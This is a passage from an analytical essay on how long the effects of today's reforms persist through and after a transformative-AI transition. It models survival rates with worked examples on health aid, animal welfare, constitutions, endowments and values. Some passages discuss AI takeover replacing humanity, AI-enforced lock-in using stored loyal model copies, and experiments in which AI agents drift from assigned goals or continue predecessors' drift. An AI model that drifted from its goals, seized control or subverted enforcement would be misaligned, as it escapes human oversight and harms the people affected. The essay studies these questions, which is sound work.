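Compared with an immediate drop to r₁, the gradual decline adds a total hazard of (rₐ − r₁)·τ. Once the decline is over, the survival curve is therefore the curve for an immediate drop multiplied by e^(−(rₐ−r₁)τ). The analyst can multiply σ by this factor and otherwise leave the switching equation unchanged.

If the rate starts at today's 0.02 and r₁ is very low, the factor is 0.82 for a τ of ten years and 0.37 for a τ of fifty years. Neither correction matters much when the plausible values of r₁ span several orders of magnitude. With a τ of 500 years, the factor is 0.00005, and a model that switched immediately to the low rate would overstate the value after arrival by a factor of about 22,000. A slow decline from a moderate rate can therefore reduce this value more than a short transition with a high rate.

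The correction works only if the decline is short compared with 1/r₁, the average duration at the final rate. If r₁ is 0.01, differences last a century on average, and a fifty-year decline covers much of the period in which they have any value. One should then sum the benefits year by year along the actual curve. A small error in the date of the switch matters less. A five-year error changes the chance that the difference is intact at arrival by about 10% at today's rate, although it can change the benefit before arrival by half or more.

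The switching equation also requires the rate to settle at some constant level above zero, and a gradual decline may never do so. Consider three curves that all start at 0.02 a year:

- The rate is 2/(t + 100). It halves in the first century and keeps falling, and the difference lasts a hundred years on average.
- The rate is 1/(t + 50). It halves in the first fifty years, and the average duration is infinite unless there is an end date. With an end date of 500 million years it is about 800 years.
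- The gap to zero shrinks by a constant percentage, with a τ of fifty years. The difference then has a 37% chance of never ending, and the same end date gives an average duration of over 180 million years.

Sandberg also argues that the human species could survive indefinitely if the hazard falls fast enough. Observers would struggle to tell these curves apart in their first few decades. After twenty years, their rates are 0.017, 0.014 and 0.013.

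## Estimating how much of an effect survives the transition

An error in σ, the share of the effect carried through the transition, changes the estimated value after arrival by the same factor. Transformative AI has never arrived, so there are no past cases from which to estimate σ. The analyst has to reason about the particular effect, and can easily go wrong by asking only whether it will survive.

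### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Let S be the state that the intervention aims at, for example a country in which a certain right is in force. Let α be the chance that the world is in S just after the transition if it was in S just before. Let β be the chance that it is in S just after if it was outside S just before. Then

σ = α − β

Let x be the probability that the world is in state S when AI arrives. Let α be the probability that it is in S just after the transition if it was in S before, and β the probability if it was not. The overall probability of S just after the transition is then xα + (1 − x)β, which equals β + x(α − β). If a campaign raises x by ten percentage points, it raises this later probability by 10(α − β) points.

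Suppose that the right has a 60% chance of being in force after the transition if it was in force before, and a 59% chance if it was not. Then σ is 0.60 − 0.59, or 0.01. Someone who uses the right's chance of survival, 0.60, as σ will overstate the campaign's later value by a factor of sixty.

β covers only worlds that still lack the right when AI arrives and gain it during the transition. If politicians would have granted the right before then, r₀ already counts this. If a richer society would grant it twenty years after the transition, that belongs in r₁.

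If AI leads to the same outcome from every starting point, α equals β and σ is zero. A stable future then adds nothing to the intervention's value, however low r₁ is. This is true whether the shared outcome is good, as when superintelligent advisers persuade everyone of the correct moral views, or bad, as when a hostile AI kills everyone.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives reasons to doubt such complete convergence. An immortal dictator could shape society according to almost any preferences, and might refuse to hear moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. Even without a dictator, people might fail to discover what is right, or discover it and not care. Competition between cultures could push societies towards one form, but people who understood that pressure could agree to resist it.

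These are good reasons to expect more than one possible outcome, but σ also depends on what determines which one occurs. If the outcome depends only on the preferences of whoever seizes power, the possible futures may differ enormously even though a law passed in 2026 has no influence on which one comes about. In that case, α and β might both be 0.3.

### Two ways to lose an effect

A transition can cancel an effect by removing the institution or practice, or by producing the same result in a world that lacked it. Suppose that the transition does one of these or changes nothing, and that the probability of each doesn't depend on the starting point. A world that started in S is still there afterward if the transition produces S or changes nothing, while a world that started outside S gets there only if the transition produces S. The difference between these two probabilities is σ, so σ equals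 the probability that the transition changes nothing.

| Chance of S, starting in S (α) | Chance of S, starting outside it (β) | Swept away | Delivered anyway | Left as it was (σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

The campaign has the same value after arrival in the top two rows, although the prospects for the right are very different. A campaigner who expects the right to be lost could try to make it more durable, while one who expects AI to deliver it anyway would do better to work on something that AI will not deliver.

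Nobody can estimate 0.60 and 0.59 separately with enough precision, because an error of two percentage points in either could triple σ or turn it negative. It is easier to estimate the table's last column directly, by listing plausible transitions and asking in how many of them the outcome would depend on whether the reform was already in place.

### Preventing extinction when something may replace humanity

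Even the effect of preventing human extinction may need to be discounted, because another civilisation could take humanity's place. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth at more than 50%, if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species did, he sees a chance of around 50% that aliens would one day settle this part of the universe. On these estimates, the region would stay empty in only about a quarter of the futures in which humans go extinct. If the replacements would be as good as humanity on average, preventing extinction is worth perhaps 75% less than it first appears.

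The 75% reduction in σ would be smaller if the replacements were worse than human civilisation, for example 37.5% if they were half as valuable. It also depends on timing, because another intelligent species might take hundreds of millions of years to evolve. In Tarsney's Earth-only model, which ends after 500 million years, a replacement would come too late to fill most of the gap. If civilisations can last until the stars burn out, the wait hardly matters. In the switching model, such late replacements belong in r₁, but an analyst who has already cut σ by 75% should not count them again in r₁.

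An AI that took over could replace humanity during the transition, but MacAskill points out that it would probably build a civilisation of its own. If S means that some civilisation exists, preventing an AI takeover makes almost no difference to S. The case for preventing a takeover rests on the judgement that a civilisation run by that AI would be worse than one run by humans, so S has to specify who is in charge.

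### A disease-control programme

A disease-control programme's σ depends on which of its effects one counts. If the effect is the absence of malaria from a region, σ is high only if the health service keeps the disease out during the upheaval and AI does not soon eliminate malaria from the regions that still have it.

Funders have begun to take seriously the possibility that AI could deliver the results they now fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, raised its 2026 commitment to charities recommended by GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) gives expected growth in future donations as the main reason and AI as a secondary one. If transformative AI goes safely, it could make the world rich enough to need less health aid, which favours spending a fixed budget sooner.

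Greater wealth does not automatically improve health, however. Coefficient Giving's $10–30 million *Request for Proposals* on health and transformative AI describes a future in which AI fits decades of biomedical progress into a few years. In that future, the main obstacles would be approving treatments and getting them to poor people. Clinical-trial networks and capable regulators take years to build, so building them now could make a difference that AI would not make by itself.

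Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) also gives reasons to doubt that better technology will be enough. New diagnostic tools still require trained staff and working supply chains. Neglected tropical diseases make up about 12% of the global disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending, and companies using AI to find drugs will still favour patients who can pay. The more these obstacles persist, the lower β is for a programme that overcomes them.

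The estimate is different for the people whom the programme saves. If S is the state in which a particular child is alive, AI cannot bring it about once the child has died, so β is zero and σ is the chance that the child lives through the transition. If the transition is peaceful, σ could plausibly be 0.9. *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending decisions*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if aligned superintelligence came soon, delaying a death until then would probably be enough to save the person for good. Its speculative examples of what funders might then buy are cheap mosquito nets that last only a year and HIV treatment that is too expensive to provide for a lifetime.

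Benefits that arrive late are the most exposed to the transition. GiveWell's case for deworming children depends largely on higher earnings in adulthood. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, another older post, estimates that raising GiveWell's discount rate from 4% to 5% to allow for AI would make deworming 19% less cost-effective, and that raising it to 7% would make it 45–46% less cost-effective. Assuming that the higher earnings start eight years after treatment and last forty years roughly reproduces both figures. Under that assumption, adding an arrival rate of 0.1 to the original 4% would remove about 84% of the value. This treats σ as zero, although someone who grew up healthier and better educated might still be better off after the transition.

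### A farmed-animal welfare law

Advocates for farmed animals have debated σ at some length, though they don't use the symbol. In *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Ben West recommend counting roughly none of an intervention's effect after the transition unless there is a specific reason to expect it to persist. Their example is a fast-food chain's pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. After the transition, the chain may no longer exist, and cages and eggs may not either.

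An estimate of the cost-effectiveness of Anima International's work in Poland assumed that companies' welfare commitments would stay relevant for a median of 37 years. Vaintrob and West's rough discount for AI cut this to nine years. If commitments lost relevance at a constant rate, the discount would raise that rate from about 1.9% to 7.7% a year, roughly equivalent to adding an arrival rate of 0.06.

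Lewis Bollard, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on farmed animals, objected in the comments. Bollard listed six possible worlds in 2050:

1. No physical humans remain.
2. People eat entirely different food.
3. People eat similar food but no longer want McDonald's.
4. Society changes radically and McDonald's survives.
5. AI matters about as much as the internet did.
6. Artificial general intelligence never comes.

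A McDonald's pledge is irrelevant in worlds 1–3 but could well endure in worlds 4–6, which Bollard did not consider clearly less likely.

In the switching model, however, worlds 5 and 6 are reasons for a lower λ and not evidence about σ, because transformative AI does not arrive in them. Only world 4 supports a σ above zero. In the same discussion, the researcher Michael Dickens gave 65% to world 1, 15% each to worlds 2 and 6, and almost nothing to world 5, which leaves about 5% for worlds 3 and 4 together. Even if all of that went to world 4, the pledge would survive in only about 6% of the futures in which transformative AI arrives. Zach Groff thought it more likely than not that AI's impact will either take over ten years or be less than radical, but this estimate also mainly concerns λ.

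The pledge could also lose its value in world 4. Michael St Jules noted that consumers made rich by automation might pay extra for cage-free eggs, in which case the change would have come anyway. West doubted that the company would honour the pledge, because companies had felt justified in abandoning such promises when egg prices rose by about 40%, and they would have a stronger justification if robots had replaced all their managers. If half of the surviving pledges would have been redundant, σ falls from 6% to 3%.

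A law may survive the transition better than a pledge. Vaintrob and West think parts of US law are unusually likely to carry over. They worry that if AI enforced rules such as the government's purchases of surplus farm products, factory farms could keep running when nobody wanted the meat. By the same reasoning, a welfare law has a high σ if the new legal order inherits it and would not have protected animals without it. But the law is worth little unless many farmed animals still exist. Vaintrob and West expect other technology to replace most of them, as tractors replaced oxen. In that case, v₁ would be close to zero even if the law remained in force.

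The surviving effect may even be harmful. West gives the example of a declaration that every being has a right not to have its genetic structure modified. If AI enforced this permanently, nobody could breed farm animals that suffer less. The value after arrival would then need a negative sign.

With a σ this low, most of the benefit has to come before AI arrives, and animal campaigns are often slow. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* says that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to have an effect. *What Animal Interventions are Fast Enough for Short AI Timelines?* adds that even after a company makes a commitment, years can pass before any particular animal is better off. The chance that AI has not arrived after four years is 67% at an arrival rate of 0.1 and 20% at a rate of 0.4.

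### A constitutional reform

MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might turn out to have influenced the very long-run future. The liberal values they wrote into a constitution have lasted, in modified but recognisable form, for more than 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and helps create AI-enforced institutions based on the same values, the founders will have steered the future in a direction they would have liked.

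The example shows how σ can be much higher for a constitution than for an ordinary law, since the people who design the new order may copy from the old one. But estimating σ still requires subtracting the chance that they would build similar institutions without the constitution. Suppose the United States has an even chance of leading the transition. If it leads, its leaders build liberal institutions in 40% of cases with the present constitution and would do so in 30% without it. If another country leads, the constitution makes no difference. σ is then 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.30), or 0.05. These probabilities are invented, but σ depends on the gap between 40% and 30%, which is smaller than either figure and harder to guess.

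For a reform passed today, σ is high if three conditions hold. The country must either influence the world order that emerges or keep enough power to run its own affairs. Whoever writes the new rules must start from the existing constitution. They must also be unlikely to add the reform if it were not already there. A small country could meet the first condition if treaties or strong defences protected its independence, since MacAskill thinks AI could enforce a constitution within one country as well as across the world.

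A right may also remain in law after the state stops protecting it. Rethink Priorities warns that AI could make surveillance cheap and end rulers' dependence on their citizens' labour, which has historically given citizens bargaining power. AI may help officials collect taxes and detect fraud where institutions already work well, but elsewhere governments may adopt the outward form of good government without the substance. An analyst who defines S as "the constitution contains the right" could therefore estimate a high σ for a right that no longer protects anyone. It is safer to define S by how the state treats people.

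### An invested endowment

Some donors expect σ to be zero for money. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, assumes that savings stop mattering after the singularity, the point at which AI transforms everything, and aims to give equal amounts each year until then. If the singularity is equally likely to come in five years or in ten, Dickens would spread half of the budget over five years and the other half over ten. This means giving 15% of the starting sum each year for the first five years and 5% a year for the next five.

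MacAskill and Tom Davidson take nearly the opposite view in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from July 2026. They argue that investments could plausibly grow 10- to 100-fold, and that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI. Donors could then hire as many AI workers as they needed, and might find bargains that large institutions were too slow to take. On this plan, the money has to keep its purchasing power only until partway through the transition, but whatever it buys must survive the rest.

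In *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, staff of the grant-making platform Manifund reply that other donors' money will grow just as fast, because much of it is already in AI companies. They imagine a donor whose billion dollars would make up half of this year's philanthropic funding. By the time that money has grown tenfold, total giving may have reached a trillion dollars a year, so the donor's share would have fallen from 50% to 1%. If impact depends on a donor's share of all giving, as they suggest, waiting would have cut the donor's impact despite the tenfold return. MacAskill's draft estimate was that a large donor might give 5% of the current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029, while Manifund recommends 30–50%.

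An endowment therefore has a high σ only if property rights hold, money still buys something useful, and other donors have not already paid for the best projects. A government could confiscate large fortunes, including the endowment. If there were no poverty left to relieve, the endowment's purpose would have been achieved without it. The people in charge may also come to want different things. MacAskill and Davidson discuss handing funds irrevocably to independent foundations bound by a constitution. They also raise crowding out by new money as a problem for their own argument, and MacAskill worries that large-scale giving may depend on lessons from experience that AI labour cannot speed up. Manifund similarly argues for giving now because new organisations need time to grow and donors need practice.

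If the analyst records the fund's growth under v₁, it should not raise σ as well.

### A change in widely held values

Values might survive the transition better than institutions, because the people who hold them may live through it. St Jules argues that cultures change mainly because new generations replace old ones, so a ten-year transition would leave most tastes and habits intact. If AI also extends lifespans, today's values could last much longer. MacAskill adds that once people can design their successors, including AI systems, they may instill the moral norms that prevail at the time. Those norms would then reflect a change in values that came a few years earlier.

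The change must reach the people or AI systems that have power when the transition happens. A shift in public opinion has little effect on σ if a few company executives or generals make the decisions. It matters more if groups divide up resources in proportion to their size or wealth, a possibility that *Beyond Existential Risk* takes seriously. Then winning over an extra 1% of people with average resources would give the new values about an extra 1% of future resources, so σ could be close to one even if the movement were far from a majority.

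Some advocates try to influence AI systems directly by changing how companies train them. Vaintrob and West doubt that these changes will last. Developers may train later systems by entirely different methods, or drop a value that annoys customers. Even an AI that cared about animals might have little influence over how they are treated, just as a kind farmer today struggles to compete with cheaper factory farms.

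σ also falls if people would have come to the new values anyway. AI could help everyone to reason better about ethics, in which case a campaign for a well-supported moral view may only bring forward something that the transition would have produced. Campaigns for views that careful reflection would not lead people to adopt face less of this problem. Their σ may be higher for that reason, but whether their success would be good is then much less certain.

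## Estimating the rate of nullifying events after the transition

Any effects of a reform that survive the transition are then subject to nullifying events at the post-arrival rate, r₁. For values, institutions and the distribution of power, a defensible r₁ could be as high as 1% a year or lower than one event in a million years. People who expect a very low rate think AI will let rulers enforce their rules indefinitely, while those who expect a higher one think competition and drift will keep changing societies as they always have.

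Both sides mostly discuss how long a regime or a set of values would last, which is only part of r₁. The rate at which a world with the reform would lose it and the rate at which a world without it would later gain it both add to r₁, so r₁ can be very low only if both worlds are stable.

### How AI could keep an institution unchanged

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and lock-in*, argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed specifications of many kinds of values, and to build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anyone will do this.

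In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill explains the method by imagining a hegemon, a single power that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last. The hegemon trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce that constitution, then puts it in charge of the country or makes every military and police AI obey the constitution and consult the AGI in disputes. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places. Working copies may change as they learn, so the hegemon regularly reloads the original to check them. MacAskill compares this arrangement to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever a question arose about the US constitution.

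The method addresses several ways institutions have failed. A stored mind can judge new cases itself, whereas a written text leaves them to interpreters whose views change. Digital error correction, which uses redundant data to repair damage, makes accidental changes extremely unlikely even over millions of years. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could destroy every copy. Natural disasters on that scale are rare, and they threaten civilisation mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight. A well-prepared AI civilisation could survive on other sources of energy.

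The hardest part is drift in an AGI's values. These may be spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, and learning something new could then shift them. An institution could respond by testing its systems and keeping them away from situations where their behaviour is unclear. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, suggests an even simpler method, in which a regime takes a snapshot of a perfectly loyal model and keeps replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies.

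The method can work without a hegemon. A single country could use it at home, and the result would last if that country kept its share of world power. Two countries could also build AI systems to enforce a treaty between them, even one that both later regretted. Each would have to verify that the other's military and police AIs were loyal to the treaty, which would require a much better understanding of what goes on inside AI systems.

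### Fewer causes of change

MacAskill also gives reasons to expect r₁ to fall even if nobody builds such an institution. Longer lives and designed successors could slow the turnover of values after the transition, as they might during it. If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, or train an AI to imitate him closely, copies of him could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army indefinitely.

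A dictator would not need to watch citizens who were designed never to rebel. People may also gain the ability to edit their own beliefs. A zealot could make himself permanently certain of a religion, and others might make similar edits under social pressure to prove their loyalty to a cause.

Outside disruptions may become rarer too. New inventions have often upset the existing order, but a society at technological maturity would have discovered nearly everything it could, so it would face no more disruptions of this kind. Better forecasting would help rulers avoid mistakes, and a world government would have no foreign rivals.

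Rival powers could also reach a lasting balance if defence became much easier than attack. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* gives reasons to expect this between star systems. An attacker would have to hit precise targets light years away, while defenders could hide behind clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. Whoever settled a system first might then keep it indefinitely.

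A difference can outlast the institutions that first produced it. MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China becomes dominant after superintelligence. Even if the dominant country's system of government later changed beyond recognition, the long-run future could still be better or worse because that country had led. r₁ may therefore be much lower for the distribution of power than for any particular law.

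### Lock-in escape velocity

A regime may not need all these technologies from the start. MacAskill imagines a new world government that will very probably stay in power for 10 years. It uses those years to make itself very likely to last another 20, and uses those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks it may already be possible.

Whether such a regime has a real chance of lasting for ever depends on how quickly its risks fall. Suppose it has a 10% chance of losing power in the first ten years. If the risk halves with each new period, to 5% over the next twenty years and 2.5% over the following forty, the chance that it never loses power is

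0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

The periods double in length while the risk per period halves, so the yearly rate has to fall to about a quarter of its previous level each time. If the yearly rate only halves, every period carries the same 10% risk. The chance of survival is then 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, after ten periods (10,230 years), and it approaches zero as more periods pass. Permanent lock-in therefore requires more than being "very likely" to survive each new period.

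The distinction matters less for the expected value of a difference that lasts as long as the regime. If the end date is 500 million years away, the average duration is about 400 million years in the first case and 40 million in the second. A constant rate of about 2.5×10⁻⁸ a year gives the same average as the second case. Both figures assume that the regime keeps strengthening its position for millions of years, a possibility that MacAskill's sequence illustrates but doesn't support with evidence.

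### How likely its proponents think lock-in is

MacAskill expects that knowing everything that had happened by 2100 would, on average, reduce the variance in an estimate of the future's value by about a third. He attributes most of this reduction to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The reduction could not be that large if every difference faded at 1% a year, because knowing the state of the world in 2100 would then barely help to predict the distant future.

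The estimate doesn't determine r₁, however, because it could mean either of two things. There might be a one in three chance that everything important settles this century, in which case r₁ could still be high in the other two thirds of futures. Or it might be certain that a third of what's important settles, in which case r₁ is very low for some kinds of difference and perhaps high for the rest.

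*Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and a co-author, says that lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction. It defines lock-in as entering an attractor or being drawn irreversibly towards one. Without a figure for extinction, the comparison sets only a relative minimum, so a reader who puts extinction at 2% would agree with it by putting lock-in at 2% or more.

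Some proponents admit they are unsure about permanence. Holden Karnofsky argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history. In a follow-up, *Weak point in "most important century"*, he identified the weak point as the idea that transformative AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. He called the series' main treatment of this idea "pretty hand-wavy".

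### The record of constant change

The simplest argument for a high r₁ is that almost nothing in human history has stayed fixed. Brian Tomasik notes in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* that nearly every political institution that once seemed robust eventually fell, from the Egyptian dynasties to the Soviet Union. He thinks it would be surprising if, out of all the forms of life in Earth's history, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values lasted for billions of years.

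MacAskill replies that a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Tomasik uses a similar image, a golf ball that rolls around until it drops into a hole, but adds that it may never fall in and that something may knock it out again. Both images show that a long period of change can end, but they give no reason to expect it to end soon. MacAskill's case for an early end depends on the claim that AI will remove the causes of past change, such as death and invention.

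Tomasik also expects so much drift before any lock-in that the values that are finally fixed may be almost completely alien to people today. Such drift would weaken the case for present reforms even if the rate after lock-in were zero. If lock-in came 300 years after the transition and the rate until then were 1% a year, only 5% of the difference that survived the transition would last until lock-in. An analyst could treat those centuries as a long turbulent phase and multiply σ by 0.05.

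Rulers might also decline to lock anything in. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends that major treaties lapse unless governments reauthorise them, and that countries delay dividing up space. Governments that followed this advice would be deliberately keeping r₁ high. MacAskill, however, expects at least some powerful people to try to entrench themselves, because they always have. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a dissenting Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. The Khmer Rouge, another of his examples, purged Cambodia in the name of ideological purity and lost power within four years. Such cases are good evidence that rulers want permanence, but weaker evidence that they can achieve it.

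### Drift in copied and self-modifying agents

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality does not produce stable values. Firms, cities and nations have no natural lifespan, and their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but its purposes change and it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that an AGI's values would be stored in a separate part that nobody had to modify.

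The proposal in *AGI and lock-in* can address some of this. A firm cannot bring back its founders as they were on the first day to ask whether they approve of the current board, but an institution with a stored AGI could do something close to that, even if the AGI's values were not in a separate part of the system. However, an AI's values are much easier to edit than a human's, and Tomasik argues that AGI could speed up drift unless there is a serious effort to protect those values.

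Self-improvement makes this worse. Tomasik quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which modifies itself a billion times, with an independent chance of failure each time, is practically certain to go wrong unless it can prove each change correct. If a system makes n modifications a year and each has a probability q of corrupting its goals, the rate of failure is

r = n · q

With one modification a day and a one in a million chance of corruption each time, the rate is 3.7×10⁻⁴ a year, or about one failure every 2,700 years. A rate of 10⁻⁶ a year would require the chance of corruption per modification to be below about three in a billion. Tomasik doubts that AIs will be able to prove their changes correct, because the most likely designs learn their behaviour and are hard to interpret.

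Checks against the original could make up for the lack of proof. If they caught and reversed 99.9% of corruptions, the rate in the first example would fall to 3.7×10⁻⁷, assuming the checker doesn't share the flaw. If three guardians each had an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, all three would fail in the same year only once in a million years on average. But if a shared weakness made all three fail at a rate of 0.1% a year, the combined rate would be at least 10⁻³. Identical copies are especially likely to share weaknesses.

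Experiments have begun to measure drift in current AI agents. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift gave agents a goal and tracked how far they departed from it over more than 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel. Every agent drifted more when the task required it to adapt over a long period and the environment pushed it towards other goals. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents, told to maximise profits for an imaginary hedge fund, held to the goal well under pressure. But when given a record of weaker agents drifting, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

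The second result matters for plans that rely on checking. A fresh copy of a loyal model lacks its predecessor's experience, but it may have to read the predecessor's records to do its job, and it could inherit the drift from them. However, these agents received their goals as instructions, and an institution meant to last would presumably use training to instil its goals more deeply. The experiments therefore identify a possible failure but do not establish how often it would occur after the transition.

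### Competition after the transition

Even if every AI kept its values perfectly, power could pass from AIs with one set of values to AIs with another. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses a possible "evolutionary future", in which competition leads to a world that almost nobody would have chosen. The rise of farming is the main historical example. Early farmers had poorer nutrition and more disease than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported larger populations, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer, although no one had chosen this for humanity.

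Digital minds could evolve much faster than biological ones, since people or other AIs could easily copy and modify them. Minds that put all their effort into work might displace those that didn't. In space, groups that used all their resources to claim more territory might outgrow groups that spent some on using the territory they had.

Assadi names three conditions that could prevent this: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of them, its probability is at least

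P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who gave these probabilities of 60%, 70% and 50% would have to put the chance of an evolutionary future at 21% or more, ignoring the possibility that extinction or an AI takeover comes first. The numbers are illustrative, but anyone very confident that r₁ is low must also be very confident that at least one of the three conditions will hold.

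MacAskill thinks a dominant power is fairly likely. In an intelligence explosion, capabilities would grow faster and faster, so a country with a small lead could soon have a decisive one. Hanson doubts that AI progress will be sudden enough for one power to take over, and forecasters still disagree about how sudden it will be. Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would face competing alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. This would limit differences with an r₁ below about 10⁻⁹ but barely affect those with a much higher rate.

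Coordination through AI-enforced treaties is also vulnerable to cheating hidden in the enforcement software. Assadi describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for a fictional nuclear inspection. The code had to give false results while looking sound to expert judges. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept. Two rival powers building a shared AI enforcer would have to rule out the same trick in a far more complicated system.

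MacAskill concedes that past defensive advantages, such as castles and trenches, were temporary. Assadi thinks it is unclear whether technology will eventually favour attack or defence. Defence might also work only for groups that put off pursuing their own goals during the earlier race for territory.

Technological maturity could make competition more influential even as it removed the shocks from new inventions. In recent centuries, Assadi argues, technology has changed so quickly that practices that suited one period rarely had time to spread everywhere before the next began. If technology stopped changing, the same practices would keep their advantage for thousands of years, and societies that lacked them might slowly lose out.

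The result might be a very stable world, but its stability would not preserve the effects of earlier reforms. If competition led to the same practices from every starting point, the spread of those practices would itself be a nullifying event. Hanson similarly distinguishes between fixed values imposed by one power and those selected by competition. Only imposition is likely to preserve an effect of what people do now. Hanson also warns that a central authority strong enough to restrain competition could end up fixing values itself.

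Some changes in power don't affect r₁. Tomasik discusses an argument by Paul Christiano that machines may adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, so a group with 1% of the world's capital could expect to keep about 1% of influence over the world. Critics replied that investments succeed or fail unpredictably, and Christiano agreed that the share would be constant only in expectation. That is enough for expected-value calculations, because if a group's share is equally likely to double or disappear, an extra percentage point today is still worth a percentage point on average. Systematic pressure against a group's share does raise r₁, for example when other groups combine to tax away a large fortune or to stop a leading power from becoming dominant.

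### Turning a verbal claim into a rate

People usually express a view about permanence as a chance of lasting some length of time. The conversion works as it did for forecasts of arrival, except that P is now the chance that a difference lasts t years:

r₁ = −ln(P) / t

The last column of the table uses the baseline reform from the switching model. This reform is worth 8.33 before AI arrives, and 1% of it survives the transition.

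| Claim about the difference | Implied r₁ | Average duration | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of lasting a century | 0.007 | 144 years | 9.5 |
| 98% likely to last a century | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5,000 years | 50 |
| 14% likely to last 10,000 years | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5,000 years | 50 |
| 90% likely to last 10,000 years | 10⁻⁵ | 95,000 years | 800 |
| 90% likely to last a million years | 10⁻⁷ | 9.5 million years | 79,000 |

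The second and third claims imply nearly the same rate, although one sounds confident and the other sceptical, so it helps to ask the same person about more than one period. Suppose a forecaster gives a difference an 80% chance of lasting a century and a 70% chance of lasting 10,000 years. The first answer implies a rate of 0.002 and the second a rate of 4×10⁻⁵, so the forecaster cannot have a single constant rate in mind. These answers place most of the danger in the first century. One can reproduce both by multiplying σ by 0.8 and setting r₁ to 1.3×10⁻⁵, the rate between the two dates.

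The claim must also be about the events that r₁ counts. If we read "high probability" in *AGI and lock-in* as 90% and take a million years as the period, the rate is about 10⁻⁷ per year. But this is the rate at which an institution built to last would fail. To estimate r₁ for a reform, the analyst still has to consider whether anyone will build such an institution, whether it will protect the reform, and whether a world without the reform would have gained it later.

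### What evidence could narrow the range

No existing data identify r₁. The historical rates at which constitutions, dynasties and religions have fallen come from societies in which people died, technology changed and rivals invaded. These rates are a guide to r₁ only if those causes persist after the transition, which is disputed. Famous survivors such as the US constitution are a biased sample, because people notice them for having survived.

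A very low rate is hard to establish even with perfect records. At a rate of r, the chance of seeing no nullifying event in N years of observation is e^(−rN), which falls to 5% when rN is about 3. N years without an event therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/N. In the baseline, AI's arrival raises the value of the reform only if r₁ is below 0.0002. Establishing this would take 15,000 years without an event under a single world government, or 75 years across 200 independent countries.

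Tests on AI systems can accumulate experience faster. If an AI completed a million simulated days of work without its goals changing, its rate of drift in those conditions would probably be below about 0.001 a year. Testers could also try to corrupt the guardians and measure how often different copies fail together. The results would cover only situations the testers thought of, and give no information about coups, rival powers or a ruler's change of mind.

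Other evidence is relevant to those risks. Engineers could find out whether two rivals can build an AI enforcer that neither can secretly subvert. Physicists could study whether a star system could hold off a much stronger attacker. As transformative AI approaches, observers should also get a clearer idea of how many powers will share control of it, and whether the rules they write for it will include expiry dates.

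## Published models in which extinction risk falls after a transition

Researchers have modelled changes in the hazard rate most fully for human extinction. In these models, an intervention lowers the chance of extinction this century, but a later extinction would end its effects. Its value therefore depends on how much extinction risk remains after this century. Many people who think the present risk is high also hold the time of perils hypothesis, that this risk will soon fall permanently to a very low level.

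Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, describe the time of perils hypothesis as considerably important to the view that preventing extinction in the near future has astronomical expected value. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, considers it as a reason to prioritize existential risk. The report is part of a Rethink Priorities series on whether expected-value reasoning robustly supports that priority.

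### If the risk never falls

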